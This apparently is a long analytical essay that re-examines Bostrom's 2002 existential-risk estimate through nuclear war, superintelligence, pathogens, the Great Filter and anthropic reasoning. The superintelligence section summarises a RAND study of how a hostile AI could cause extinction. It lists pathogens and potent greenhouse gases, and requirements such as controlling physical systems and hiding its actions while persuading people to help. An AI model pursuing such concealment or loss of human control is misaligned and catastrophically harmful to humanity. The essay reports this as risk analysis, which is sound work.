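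The main climatic fear is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests around the world. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by Congress, proposed four scenarios for researchers to model, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, an assumption that no longer matches the world's stockpiles.

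The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. It traced the effects of nuclear war from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. It concluded that nobody can yet precisely quantify the environmental and social outcomes of any given war. Bostrom's remark that the climatic effects were poorly known is therefore still largely true.

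Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that existing studies mostly agree that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. They disagree about whether the fires would send enough soot that high. University scientists tend to predict severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to predict milder ones. Ross suspects that institutional interests explain much of the split, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

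Even the more pessimistic models of nuclear war do not predict extinction. In one that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between the United States and Russia kills over five billion people but could leave up to three billion alive. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, agrees. His team studied whether a hostile AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

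Nuclear war therefore looks less likely to cause sudden extinction than it did in 2002. Bostrom's point about collapse holds up better. If the survivors never rebuilt, the outcome would be a crunch, so a reader who lowers the probability of a nuclear bang may have to add some of it back to the total as a crunch. His warning about future arsenals also still applies, since Ross reports that essentially all nuclear states are modernising or expanding theirs.

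### Superintelligence

Simulation shutdown, third on the 2002 list, depends on Bostrom's simulation argument, and evidence about weapons or diseases has no bearing on it. He gave the next entry, badly programmed superintelligence, one short paragraph. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its makers gave it a goal that leaves out everything else they care about, not because it hates anyone. In a footnote, Bostrom dismisses the more familiar story, a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human intelligence, as extremely improbable.

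Many AI researchers now take the danger seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 of them in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Many leading researchers still think such an outcome is highly unlikely. The survey is good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond Bostrom's early readers, but weaker evidence about what advanced AI will do, because people who are expert at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

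Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Two methods looked possible, though immensely difficult. One was a combination of engineered pathogens. The other was to manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

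They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that specialises in these risks, replies that an AI would not need to hurry. Once humans had lost control they would probably not regain it, and the AI could take billions of years to kill those who remained. This is a good answer to the objection that isolated survivors would be hard to find, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control, which much of the disagreement is about.

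An AI disaster also need not kill everyone to count toward Bostrom's total. Vermeer's team deliberately ignored anything short of extinction, but a permanent loss of control that left humans alive could be a crunch or a shriek. Superintelligence now has a better claim to first place than any other entry on the list, and Bostrom's change of order in 2006 was an improvement.

### Engineered pathogens

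Bostrom worried that "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might create a virus that spread unnoticed for a long time and then killed nearly everyone it infected. He pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. He was most troubled that they had quickly published the work, and he could not see how open research would keep such knowledge contained.

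Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that a pathogen with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To bring eight billion people down to 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of them, including people who had shut themselves away as soon as they heard of it. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed with nearly 100% lethality, but saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction.

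Mirror bacteria might overcome that obstacle. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they argued that such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. If so, hiding from other people would be a poor defence, because the bacteria could spread through the environment and attack crops as well. The danger is still hypothetical, but the warning comes from scientists in the relevant field, and Bostrom's 2002 list contains nothing quite like it.

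Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one paper that calls the chance of extinction "extremely low", and Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. Advances in biology have made dangerous work cheaper and easier since 2002. Ranking engineered pathogens fifth, behind both nanotechnology and nuclear war, would be hard to justify today.

### The lower entries

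Asteroids are the one case in which later evidence clearly changed a number. Bostrom wrote that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or 1 in 5,000 per century, and that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous objects. Astronomers have now tracked 95% of asteroids of that size. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, which is 24 times lower.

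Natural disease and physics disasters also look like weaker threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Bostrom's argument for a physics disaster was that experiments sometimes produce things no theory predicted, though he noted that cosmic rays regularly cause more energetic collisions than any accelerator does. By 2006 he and the physicist Max Tegmark had published what he called "a very reassuring upper bound" on the risk.

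Bostrom ranked runaway warming last in 2002, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites several authors who still rate the direct risk of extinction from climate change as very low, though others complain that scientists have hardly studied the worst cases. Bostrom did not consider deliberate warming, which might be possible with the potent greenhouse gases Vermeer describes. Such a case would be awkward for the direct method. If an AI killed everyone by heating the planet, the disaster would fit two of the eleven entries, and a careless calculation would count it twice.

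The seventh entry, "something unforeseen", is impossible to test. Bostrom ranked it above natural disease and asteroids because he thought it foolish to assume that we had already imagined every serious danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh goes further and suggests that technologies nobody has yet developed may be the greatest direct threat of extinction. That may well be right, but an estimate for unknown dangers can be almost any size, and a large one could account for much of the 25% with very little evidence to support it.

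### From a better order to a total

A list based on the evidence of 2025 and 2026 would probably begin with superintelligence and engineered pathogens, with nuclear war and nanotechnology further down. We couldn't infer from this ranking whether the total probability should be higher or lower than in 2002, because the increase at the top might be larger or smaller than the decrease elsewhere.

Ord did attach numbers to his hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord's total of 1 in 6 for the coming century includes 1 in 10 for AI. With 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, that leaves about 3% for everything else. Readers can see that the AI figure matters most and can replace it with their own. But Ord claims only to have the right order of magnitude. If the AI figure were three times too high or too low and the rest stayed the same, the total would be about 10% or 37%, respectively.

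Bostrom's ranking shows which dangers one well-informed person took most seriously, and his reasons are specific enough for others to check. It does not show how far apart he thought the entries were, or whether other people who had studied the same hazards would have agreed with him. The 25% estimate also does not seem to have depended on the order, since he still cited it in 2006, after moving superintelligence ahead of nuclear war.

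## The Great Filter: what an apparently empty sky says about our future

Bostrom's first indirect argument starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of life beyond the Earth. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, given that there are so many stars. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any trace of them.

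*The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), turned the puzzle into an argument about human survival. Bostrom includes Hanson's scenario of a race to colonise space among his "whimpers". Hanson thanks Bostrom for comments in the acknowledgements, using his Swedish first name, Niklas, so Bostrom had known the argument for some time when he wrote his own paper.

### From a dead universe to a filter

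Living things on Earth have spread into every niche they could reach. Hanson therefore expects some of our descendants to colonise other stars once they can, even if most people prefer to stay home. He thinks the chance that they start within the next million years is better than one in a thousand. Such an expansion would be hard to miss from a distance, because colonists would surround stars with solar collectors or take them apart for materials. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by lifeless physical processes.

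Hanson concludes that no civilisation has ever expanded in this way, at least none whose effects have had time to reach us. That part of the universe has about a billion trillion stars, so the chance that any one of them produces an expanding civilisation must be tiny. He lists nine steps along the way:

1. the right kind of star system
2. a molecule that can reproduce, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
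4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. expansion across space

At least one of these steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies among the early steps, humanity has already passed it. If it lies between our present stage and expansion, something stops nearly every civilisation like ours, and we should expect it to stop us too.

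An empty sky doesn't tell us whether the Great Filter is behind us or ahead of us. We would see one if life almost never began, or if life began on millions of planets and nearly every civilisation then destroyed itself. Our own existence doesn't settle the question either, since all observers must come from a planet where the early steps succeeded. A disputed rule called the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would point towards a late filter. That leaves biology as the main evidence. Hanson argues that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our future probably is.

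### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Suppose someone believes that a single step does nearly all the filtering. She thinks there is a 40% chance that this step is the origin of life, a 40% chance that it is a later step in our past, and a 20% chance that it is still to come. These figures are invented to illustrate how a discovery would change her view.

Astronomers then find microbes that arose independently of life on Earth. If the origin of life were the filter, two origins in one solar system would be almost impossible, so she drops that explanation. The other two had a combined probability of 60%, which she scales up to 100%. The probability that the filter lies in our future rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%.

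Discovering a more advanced organism would rule out more past steps as the Great Filter. In the table below, the stages between simple cells and animals account for 30 of the 40 percentage points given to later past steps.

| Location of the filter | Before any discovery | After finding microbes | After finding animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| From simple cells to animals | 30% | 50% | 0% |
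| From animals to humans | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Still to come | 20% | 33% | 67% |

Finding harmless microbes that arose independently on another planet would make us more pessimistic about humanity's future, because we could no longer explain the apparently empty sky by saying that life hardly ever begins. This is why Bostrom wrote in 2002 that finding independent life on another planet would be "bad news", and that multicellular life would be "especially depressing".

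By the same reasoning, finding nothing is good news, and Hanson thought this should encourage people to search. But the good news may be slight. Suppose a search of Mars has only a 10% chance of finding life even if life begins easily. A failed search would then lower the future's share from 20% to about 19%, because the search was likely to fail whether or not life begins easily.

### What the argument could add to the 25%

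Bostrom thought that the known history of evolution was consistent with a filter in our past. He named several steps that might be improbable enough to be the filter, including the first self-replicating molecules, the change from simple to complex cells, and sexual reproduction. He concluded that, given what biologists then knew, such arguments "cannot tell us very much" about humanity's chances of reaching posthumanity, though they might offer "subtle hints". He didn't say which way the hints pointed. He considered the argument before giving his 25% minimum, but it can't have given that figure much support.

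Showing that most of the Great Filter lies in our past would not show that we are safe, as Hanson's arithmetic illustrates. He guesses that there were about nine hard biological steps, and adds one for getting the right planet and star and another for humanity either succeeding or destroying itself. If each of the eleven steps has on average a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of passing them all is 1 in 10²². With about 10²¹ stars, that is enough to explain why the sky appears empty. Ten of the eleven steps are behind us in this calculation, but our chance of passing the last one is still only 1%.

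A 25% risk is far too small to do any noticeable filtering. If every civilisation at our stage faced it, three-quarters would survive. The filter has to reduce the number of civilisations by about 21 powers of ten. A 25% risk would account for roughly an eighth of one power, and a 1% risk for even less. Nobody can estimate the biological steps precisely enough for such a small difference to show, so we can't use an empty sky to choose between 1% and 25%.

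The sky could be evidence only for a much more extreme hypothesis, that almost every civilisation fails. Even a probability of 20% for that hypothesis, which the person in the example gave it, would take her most of the way to Bostrom's 25% minimum before she considered any weapon or disease. But Bostrom didn't give the hypothesis a probability. The filter also concerns visible expansion, and a civilisation could fail to expand without suffering an existential disaster. Hanson points out that interstellar travel might be practically impossible, in which case we could have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

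### Bostrom's hope for a dead planet

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2007 talk for BBC Radio 3, *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope*, and expanded the talk into an essay for MIT Technology Review, *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008). He hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile, writing that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

Much of the essay explains why we should expect to see other civilisations if they are common. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Self-copying probes could settle all of it within a couple of million years at 10% of the speed of light, or in about twenty million years at 1%. Either period is short compared with the billions of years it took intelligent life to evolve here. Some civilisations might stay at home, but a single one that didn't could fill the galaxy. Bostrom admits he can't rule out a galaxy full of aliens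 who are all hiding from us, but he finds this unlikely and sets it aside.

He also gives two tests for a past step that might be the filter. The step should have happened only once and taken a very long time after the conditions for it were in place. Eyes and flight fail the first test because they evolved several times. Complex cells do well on both, since as far as anyone knows they evolved once, about 1.8 billion years after simple ones. The change from our recent ancestors to *Homo sapiens* was quick by geological standards, so it is a weaker candidate.

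A future filter would have to destroy virtually all advanced civilisations, because even a few survivors could colonise the galaxy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore poor candidates, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. A thousand-year social collapse is also a poor candidate, because a civilisation on a planet billions of years older than ours would have had time to recover from many such collapses. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is some technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

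The silence therefore adds no support for most of the hazards on Bostrom's 2002 list. Superintelligence, which he includes among the possible dangers in the essay, is hard to use as an explanation for the silence, because a machine that turned its own solar system into a calculator might go on to do the same to other stars. It would then be as visible as any other coloniser, and we would still have to explain why we don't see it.

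The essay is much gloomier in tone than the paragraph in the 2002 paper, but its conclusion is similar. Bostrom gives no probability that the filter lies ahead. He says that if Mars turns out to be barren, we would have "some grounds for hope", and adds that there could be one improbable step behind us and another ahead of us.

### Whether the silence needs explaining

Bostrom and Hanson think the empty sky needs a special explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it shouldn't surprise us. All three worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Toby Ord later estimated existential risk at one in six.

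Sandberg and his co-authors begin with the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. They object to the usual practice of entering one best guess for each factor, because it treats every guess as certain.

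"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at any star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. Several factors are sometimes very small at once, and a calculation that uses only the best guesses leaves out that possibility.

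The real uncertainties are much larger. The paper lets the rate at which life begins vary over some 200 powers of ten, because nobody knows how likely lifeless chemicals are to assemble into something that can evolve. With that range, and before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

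They then take into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars raise the first figure only slightly, from 52% to between 53% and 57%. Assuming that civilisations would have settled the galaxy by now raises it to 99.6%. The result therefore depends heavily on Hanson's view that civilisations expand.

The effect of the silence on Bostrom's 25% depends mostly on which factor it changes. In these calculations it cuts the typical estimate for how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it at most roughly halves the estimate for how long civilisations last, because the model only allows lifetimes from a hundred years to ten billion. Even if civilisations were very short-lived, a galaxy where life was common enough would still contain some, whereas an extremely rare origin of life could easily leave a galaxy empty.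 The paper concludes that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

Anyone who raised their estimate of existential risk because of the Fermi paradox should therefore lower it again. Bostrom would have had little to correct, because he took little from the argument in 2002. The result depends on the authors' judgement of how uncertain the early steps are. They say it could fail if we knew the past factors to within seven powers of ten, and the discovery of independent life on Mars would remove much of the uncertainty. The paper is thus compatible with Bostrom's claim that such a discovery would be bad news.

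### Hard steps in our past

The timing of evolution might show whether the early steps were improbable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match would be an odd coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than any planet has. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the rare exceptions tend to produce it late.

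Carter explained this by proposing one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within the time available. When *n* such steps all happen, the last comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the period, which is halfway for one step. Later models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years. We would then be 4.6 billion years into a period of about 5.6 billion, or 82% of the way through, which fits four or five steps better than one or two.

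Hanson illustrates the theory with five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when the person succeeds, the last two locks take about a quarter of an hour each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the gaps between them can't show how hard each one was. Hanson found roughly this pattern in the fossil record. He thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

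If the theory is right, it is mildly reassuring, because the filter could then be in our past. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

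People call these steps improbable mainly because they believe each happened only once. But something can happen several times and leave only one line of survivors. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done something similar around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have known they existed. The first success can also prevent a second. Once oxygen-producing microbes had spread, they may have outcompeted any newcomers whose version of the chemistry was still evolving.

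Mills and colleagues have another explanation for our late arrival. Humans need at least half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. We may have appeared soon after the planet became fit for us. The rise in oxygen might have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved.

They say they have offered astronomers a testable alternative to the hard-steps theory, but they don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of any kind of life should be rare.

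Evidence for their alternative would raise the estimate of existential risk, because fewer past steps would be left to explain the silence. The team doesn't draw this conclusion. They say the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps theory, so doubts about the theory also apply to the filter. That seems wrong, since Hanson infers the filter from the empty sky and uses the timing of evolution only to ask where the filter might be. A better reply is their remark that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. There could also be an early filter without hard biological steps if few planets start out with the right size, composition and orbit. For now, the reassessment weakens one reason for optimism and justifies only a small increase in the risk estimate.

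### The rock in Jezero Crater

The discovery Bostrom hoped nobody would make may have come closer in 2025. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstones that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in an ancient river valley. The rocks contain organic carbon, and tiny nodules and spots rich in two iron minerals, probably vivianite and greigite. The carbon appears to have taken part in the low-temperature reactions that formed these minerals.

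On Earth, microbes can drive reactions of this kind, but the reactions can also happen without life. According to the press release on Scimex, a science news site, the team wants more research into both possibilities. The rover drilled a core from one of the rocks, and Hurowitz and colleagues conclude that laboratories on Earth would have to analyse it to determine where the minerals and organic matter came from.

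More results came in June 2026. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that rover data had confirmed large, complex carbon molecules. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, quotes a description of the measurements, which include hundreds of detections in two mudstones, as the most robust evidence of organic matter in the crater. This strengthens the case that the ingredients for life were there, but meteorites also contain complex carbon. The finding remains a possible sign of life, "not a life detection", according to Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026).

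An earlier claim of life on Mars gives reason for caution. Hanson wrote his essay partly in response to a 1996 announcement of apparent microbial traces in a Martian meteorite, which most scientists now doubt. He also noted that meteorites might have carried life between Mars and Earth. If Martian microbes were related to us, we would learn little from them about how easily life begins.

The person in the earlier example can still adjust her estimate. She started with a 10% chance of finding life on Mars if life begins easily, and a 6% chance overall. Suppose she raises the 6% to 20% because of the rover's results, counting only life that arose independently. The probability that the filter lies ahead then rises from 20% to about 22%. Proof of independent life would raise it to 33%, but the core that might provide that proof is still on Mars.

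## The doomsday argument and the record of past survival

Unlike the Great Filter argument, which depends partly on what astronomers find on other planets, the doomsday argument needs only a rough count of the people who have lived so far. Its conclusion is that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. Bostrom discussed the argument shortly before giving his 25% minimum, but it didn't contribute to that figure because he thought that applying it to our own situation was a mistake.

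In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom credits Brandon Carter, the physicist who proposed the hard-steps theory, with discovering the doomsday argument. Carter did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate of a 30% risk Bostrom later cited, first set it out clearly in print in 1989.

### From a birth rank to a forecast

Suppose two urns look the same, but one holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 in each urn. You toss a coin to choose an urn, draw a ball at random and find that it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so you should now be 99.999% sure that you chose the ten-ball urn.

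Leslie reasoned about human history in the same way. By Bostrom's figures, about 60 billion people had been born by the start of the 21st century. Leslie was an extraordinarily early human if humanity is going to spread through the galaxy, perhaps among the first 0.00001% who will ever live, but his position was fairly ordinary if humanity is about to die out. He thought we should prefer to see our position as ordinary unless we have evidence to the contrary, and should therefore take early extinction more seriously.

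Bostrom stated the principle behind this more exactly as the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, each of us should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class, the set of beings we count as relevantly like ourselves. If that class contains every human who will ever live, you are equally likely to have any birth rank.

Bostrom's worked example allows only two possibilities. Under H₁, 200 billion humans will ever live, and under H₂, 200 trillion. Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the rest gives H₁ a probability of 5% and H₂ 95%. Let R be the fact that your birth rank is about 60 billion. Somebody has that rank under either hypothesis, but the chance that it is you is 1 in 200 billion under H₁ and 1 in 200 trillion under H₂, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light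 of evidence, then gives:

P(H₁ | R) = P(R | H₁)P(H₁) ÷ [P(R | H₁)P(H₁) + P(R | H₂)P(H₂)]

= (0.05 ÷ 200 billion) ÷ [(0.05 ÷ 200 billion) + (0.95 ÷ 200 trillion)] ≈ 0.98

The probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%. Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities, so the result still depends on the starting probability. Someone who first gave the smaller total one chance in 100,000 would end at about 1%. He also hoped that people who accepted the argument would work to improve the odds, for instance through nuclear disarmament.

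The forecast is of how many births remain, not how many years remain. Under H₁, about 140 billion births remain. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year and the last would come in about 930 years. If the birth rate fell far enough, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years without any disaster.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a simpler version in 1993. If our place in the sequence of births is random, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%. The number of future births would then be between 1/39 and 39 times the number of past births, or between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything else we know. Gott had used the same rule to predict how long Stonehenge would last. Bostrom replies that a terrorist about to blow up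 Stonehenge should not estimate its future from its age. Leslie's version avoids this problem by starting from a probability based on ordinary evidence.

### Why Bostrom did not apply it

The doomsday argument would have made 25% look far too low. If H₁ starts with a probability of 25% instead of 5%, the calculation above raises it to 99.7%. Even a starting probability of 1% rises to 91%. The two totals are artificial, and a more realistic range would change these results, but anyone who applied the argument would have little reason to settle on an estimate near 25%.

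In the 2002 paper, Bostrom allows that the doomsday argument "may be theoretically sound", but says our situation does not meet some of the conditions for using it. In *Anthropic Bias* he writes, "I think DA ultimately fails". A chapter of that book defends the argument against objections he considers invalid, so someone who read only that chapter might think he accepts it.

The comparison with the urns may not hold. Before looking at the number on your ball, you would know all about the urns and nothing about the ball, so you could say how likely each number was. To treat your birth rank in the same way, you would have to imagine knowing everything you now know about germ warfare and asteroids, but not whether you were the thousandth human or the 60 billionth. Bostrom finds it unclear whether anyone can conceive of such a situation, which he regards as a gap in the argument rather than a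 refutation of it.

Bostrom's main reason concerns the reference class, which must include all the people who may come after us for the doomsday argument to work. He thinks the class should leave out rocks and bacteria and should not exclude people because of their sex or social status, but many cases are much less clear, such as uploaded minds or descendants whom technology has changed almost beyond recognition. If we exclude them, a future containing trillions of them would not make our position unusual, and the argument would give us no reason to think that future less likely.

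A very wide reference class also has strange consequences, which Bostrom explores in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (2001). Suppose Adam and Eve are the first two humans and know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. They firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If Adam thinks of himself as a random sample of all humans, he should find it extremely unlikely that he is one of the first two out of billions, and so he should confidently expect the deer to appear.

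In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom's solution is to let the reference class vary. He applies the self-sampling assumption to moments in observers' lives instead of whole lives, and allows moments in very different circumstances to belong to different classes. Adam then need not see himself as a random draw from a group that includes billions of later people, and neither need we. Bostrom does not let the class shrink to those in exactly our position, because that would make some theories of cosmology untestable. But he leaves some room for choice among the wider classes, so a person who insists on the widest one could still accept the doomsday argument.

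Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases. Azhar and Linnemann (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle* that the phrase "our presence as observers" has no unique interpretation. Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that reasoning about observers needs no special method, because the same problem arises for any set of things when we are unsure how the selection works.

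### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption is a quicker way to escape the doomsday argument. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence that many observers exist, so a hypothesis with a thousand times as many observers gets a thousand times the weight before you consider your birth rank.

| Stage | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
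| After applying the self-indication assumption | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After adding the birth rank | 5% | 95% |

The two adjustments cancel exactly, leaving the probabilities that came from ordinary evidence.

Bostrom rejects this assumption because of a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher applies the assumption and tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom finds this absurd. A defender of the assumption could reply that the doomsday argument is also presumptuous, because it makes early extinction almost certain without any new evidence about the dangers. Bostrom can answer that he rejects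 both the assumption and the doomsday argument, but then his case against the doomsday argument depends entirely on his theory of reference classes.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) considers different ways observers could be spread through the universe, and argues that giving extra weight to larger populations does not cancel the doomsday argument. Its main result is that the annual risk of global catastrophe is now above 0.2%. A constant annual risk of 0.2% would add up to 25% in about 144 years. The closeness to Bostrom's figure is a coincidence, because the paper's result relies on the doomsday argument, which he declined to apply. The paper also allows for humanity surviving as long as the Sun shines steadily, but only with an average population of about 10,000.

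Katja Grace pointed out in her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, that the self-indication assumption restores a reason for pessimism because it favours a late filter. If the filter is ahead of us, many civilisations reach our stage before failing, so there are more observers in our position than if the filter is behind us and few civilisations get this far.

The person in the earlier example gave a 20% probability to a filter still to come. If a late filter would mean a million times as many civilisations at our stage, the self-indication assumption raises that probability to more than 99.999%. The assumption would also remove much of the reassurance from the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, because it favours the part of their range in which life begins easily. Someone who adopts it to avoid one argument for doom may therefore face another.

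### Why observers always find that they have survived

In 2002, Bostrom warned against concluding too quickly from the record of past survival that fatal disasters are rare. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and life on Earth for nearly four billion. But even if life on most Earth-like planets died out before intelligence evolved, everyone able to ask about the risk would live on one of the exceptions.

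In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines that we could communicate by telepathy with every intelligent species in the universe. We ask each species whether intelligent life evolved on its planet, and all of them say yes. We learn nothing from their answers about how often intelligent life fails to evolve, because we asked only on planets where it exists. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who exist can collect evidence.

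Bostrom did not claim to know how large the effect was. He asked whether, if natural disasters often wiped out life on planets like ours, we should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are". He thought the answer depended on the unsolved problem of the reference class. He therefore based his 2002 view that the greatest dangers come from advanced civilisation on his survey of hazards, and left open whether humanity's long survival supported it.

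### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to measure the bias. Their simplest example is a volcanic super-eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and that humans would have only a 10% chance of surviving.

Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would go a million years without an eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 would each have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. If no one could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one on record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history of the probability of events that would certainly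 kill everyone.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the part of the past that we could not have observed the anthropic shadow. It covers large, recent disasters, and they suggest that the ages of the Earth's craters may show a trace of it. Almost no known craters are both very large and very young. The clearest exception is 65 million years old and comes from the impact linked to the death of the dinosaurs, which did not prevent humans from evolving much later.

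According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow matters for estimates of hazards that are quite uncertain, could have destroyed our ancestors, and have a frequency that scientists infer mainly from traces on Earth. Super-eruptions fit this description well. Asteroids now fit it less well because astronomers can look for them directly, and what they see doesn't depend on what happened to our ancestors. The shadow doesn't apply to most human-made dangers, which have too little history for it to distort.

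### Limits on natural risk

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a way to avoid the bias. They considered disasters that would destroy a planet or make it permanently lifeless, including those that some people feared particle accelerators would cause. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays already cause more energetic collisions and the Earth is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived.

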